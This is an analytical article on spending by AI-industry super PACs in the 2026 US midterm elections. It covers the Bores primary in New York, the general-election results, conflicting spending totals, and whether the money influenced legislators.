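Vlasto used to be a spokesperson for Fairshake, according to HR NEWS, in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*.

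The $140 million reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) covers Leading the Future and all its affiliates. The main committee took in only about $76 million by 14 October, according to Federal Election Commission filings cited in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Nearly all of that came from the Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman households, which gave $25 million each. The committee raised hardly anything after March. The rest of the $140 million may have gone directly to the affiliates, or to the nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors. Some of it may have been pledged but never paid.

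This is a very narrow base for a group that presented itself as a coalition of leading AI companies. OpenAI has stressed that it is independent of the network, although its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the network, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on condition that the money not go to elections. The donations could still help campaigns indirectly, because the nonprofit could use them for public education and spend more of its other money on elections. Between April and June, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, so voters could not find out where most of that money came from.

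The networks differ less on policy than their advertising suggests. Both support some guardrails, especially for children. Leading the Future wants a single national framework, and its nonprofit urged Congress to adopt the White House's March plan to override state laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Public First has defended those laws, though Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law.

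Smaller groups also joined in. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers founded in June 2026 with money from tech workers, campaigns for strict safety rules and against industry-backed candidates. On the industry's side, Innovation Council Action pledged around $100 million, according to The Next Web (2026), and Meta set up its own super PAC to fight state regulation.

### New York's 12th district

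Alex Bores, co-sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan in October 2025. Leading the Future chose him as its first target the next month. WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes an early advertisement that warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". By primary day, Governor Hochul had softened the act and Leading the Future said it supported the final version, but it kept attacking Bores because he had wanted the stronger version.

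Think Big spent about $8 million against Bores. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, which leaves about $13 million spent for him by Public First, while NDTV Profit gives $15 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts $19 million, but includes other groups that favour regulation. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also put $10 million behind Bores's main rival, Micah Lasher. Together with Think Big's money, that makes about $18 million spent against Bores or for Lasher, so neither side clearly outspent the other, although the AI groups backing Bores spent roughly twice as much as Think Big.

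Lasher won on 23 June with 39 per cent of the vote, and Bores came second. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attack had helped Bores. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of victory. Bores blamed "oligarchs" for his defeat, but also told Sledge that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a tech trade group, thought Public First had failed too, because it had wanted to claim credit for electing a champion of AI regulation.

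Calvin's polling comparison is weaker evidence than he implies. Most candidates are little known eight months before a primary, and Bores would presumably have gained some support as voters learned who he was. Still, Public First would hardly have spent $13 million or more on an obscure state legislator if the industry hadn't made him famous. The attack probably made Bores a serious contender. The finish was so close that the advertisements may also have taken enough votes from him to decide the race.

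Either way, the result did little for Leading the Future's policy aims. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Calvin noticed that Leading the Future didn't celebrate and took this as an admission that it hadn't caused the defeat. A simpler explanation is that it had nothing to celebrate, because it had spent $8 million and another supporter of the RAISE Act had won.

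The network also lost donors over the race. Brockman called off a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected. In mid-October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, made it known that he wouldn't give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

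Bores gained fame and money, as Leicht predicted the targets of such attacks would, but nothing in the race shows that the attention led to harsher rules.

### The November results

In early counts, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had won seats in Congress and two races were undecided. In one of those, in Mississippi, the Democrat Scott Colom later beat Cindy Hyde-Smith, the Republican senator whom Leading the Future had backed (CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*). The final total is therefore 41 or 42. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Carson had said in the summer that the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races.

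Among competitive general elections, the industry spent the most in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. NDTV Profit puts the spending at $4.1 million, perhaps because it counted before the last filings came in.

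Aaron Flint's campaign in Montana shows the difference between primaries and general elections. American Mission spent $877,000 on advertisements in the Republican primary, which Flint won by 30 points. By mid-October, it had also provided nearly half of the $1.2 million in outside money supporting him in the general election (Thomas, 2026, *Forstag Outraises Flint by Nearly $1 Million as House Race Tightens*), but he lost. Guardrails Alliance had spent more than $1 million against him and a similar amount against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who also lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

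Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat after the network gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's first AI law, made his record on AI regulation central to his campaign and also won with the network's help.

### How much did they spend?

News reports give very different sums for the same election, mostly because they count different things.

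| Sum | What it covers | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $27.4 million | Leading the Future's network, primaries only | UA.News, from TechCrunch |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future's network, general election | Stan, from WIRED |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future, whole campaign | NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | Public First, whole campaign, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
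| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats | Stan, from Tech Influence Watch |

The two networks' own totals come to $117 million, which is $38 million more than the tracker Tech Influence Watch found in races for Congress. Part of the gap is spending on state elections, such as the at least $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida. Much of the rest is probably spending on "issue ads" by nonprofits. These ads can praise or criticise a candidate without counting as election spending if they avoid phrases such as "vote for". The networks also have to pay for staff and offices.

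Adding up the committees' accounts would also count some money twice. Leading the Future's main committee had paid out about $52 million by mid-October, but $47 million of this went to other committees, which then spent it. The $79 million is the best measure of what the AI super PACs spent on congressional candidates, and more than a quarter of it was spent on Bores.

The filings also omit much about where the money ended up. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

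These sums are large for a single issue but small for the election as a whole. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million. Andreessen and Horowitz together contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, so Leading the Future was not the main recipient of its founders' money.

### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future's success rate of about 85 per cent is weak evidence of its influence, because many of the candidates it supported were in safe seats. House incumbents usually win re-election more than nine times in ten, so a donor could match that rate by giving small sums only to incumbents.

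The networks mostly avoided general elections that either party could win. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to such races, according to Sledge. Late money for Graham raised that share somewhat, but the $4.8 million spent for her is about 6 per cent of the $79 million.

Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had pulled back because they realised how unpopular AI had become. That can't be the whole explanation, because Public First also pulled back, and its message was popular. Public First may have been short of cash, since its three super PACs had only about $2 million left at the end of June. Leading the Future had $31.5 million in its main account then and ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. It said primaries offered better value, because advertising there can make a candidate known and shape the candidate's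 views on AI.

Research supports that choice. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled dozens of field experiments, mostly on canvassing, mail and phone calls, and estimated that campaign contact in general elections persuades almost nobody on average. Most voters already prefer one party. In a primary they can't use party to decide, so advertising can influence them more.

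The primaries are therefore better evidence of the network's effect, though they are also hard to interpret. By early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Many of the winners were incumbents. In Illinois, the network spent $1.4 million on Jackson and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, both former members of Congress running again. Bean won, but cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups also helped her.

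Counting seats also hides expensive defeats. On election night, White's *Election results* tallied crypto and AI super PAC spending on earlier primaries for 88 congressional seats. The PACs got the result they wanted in 80 seats (91 per cent), but $37.6 million of the $133.8 million they spent (28 per cent) was on the losing side.

National politics outweighed whatever effect the money had in November. Democrats gained nine Senate seats and won 260 House seats, Daily Kos' *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke* reported after the last recounts. An unpopular war and the cost of living hurt Republicans everywhere, and they also lost Senate seats in Texas, Iowa and Kansas the night Graham lost his. That weakens Carson's claim that Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". The Democratic wave also made Public First's results look better,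 since most of its winning candidates were Democrats.

The advertisements rarely mentioned AI. American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior" and only briefly mentioned technology investment and defeating China, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). One advertisement praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies, and another quoted Trump's praise of Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported. We therefore can't infer voters' views on AI rules from their votes for these candidates.

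### Did the money change anyone's behaviour?

The super PACs may have been trying to influence politicians more than voters. Molly White, who runs Tech Influence Watch, argued before the New York primary that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). Kovacevich read Leading the Future's message as a warning that anyone who pushes for regulation without the industry's input will become a target, and Public First's as a promise to support those same people.

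The politicians who have reacted in public don't seem frightened of the super PACs. Doug Fiefia attacked AI super PAC money in his Utah primary and won. Donalds accepted the network's help in Florida and then supported state regulation. Ben McAdams, one of its top beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". By contrast, Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, said after his win that federal legislation should preserve American innovation and competitiveness. But a super PAC picks candidates who already seem friendly, so Panetta might have said the same without the money.

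Public defiance by some legislators also doesn't show that others weren't afraid, since a legislator who decides not to write a bill out of fear is unlikely to announce it. The Bores race offers a specific reason to worry about this. Lasher held much the same views as Bores and had co-sponsored the same act, but Leading the Future left him alone because he hadn't led the fight for it. Other legislators could reasonably conclude that they can safely vote for AI regulation but risk being targeted if they lead a bill. If so, the money would reduce the number of bills introduced without changing any recorded votes.

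Researchers could test for this by comparing who sponsored AI bills before and after November 2025, when the attack on Bores began, in states where many legislators hoped to run for Congress and in states where few did. For Congress, they could compare the members whom Leading the Future helped with similar members who got nothing, using each member's record on AI from before the money arrived. To measure the effect on voters, the networks could run advertisements only in randomly chosen areas, or outsiders could compare neighbouring towns in different television markets. A quicker check would be to compare Graham's result with those of other Republicans on the same South Carolina ballot.

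None of the tallies of wins and spending makes this kind of comparison, so they can't show an effect in either direction. Wiener and Rutinel's promotions to Congress suggest that sponsoring a strict AI bill needn't end a political career. Four months after Leading the Future spent millions in Illinois's congressional primaries, the state also required audits of frontier developers, though that money wasn't aimed at the state legislature.

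Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules on political money, expects the spending to benefit donors once the new Congress begins, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The main benefit may be access to members who can delay or weaken a bill. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members will be much more afraid of voters than of the super PACs.

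Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, responded to the results by pointing out that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. But that requirement would have protected the industry even if Leading the Future had spent nothing.
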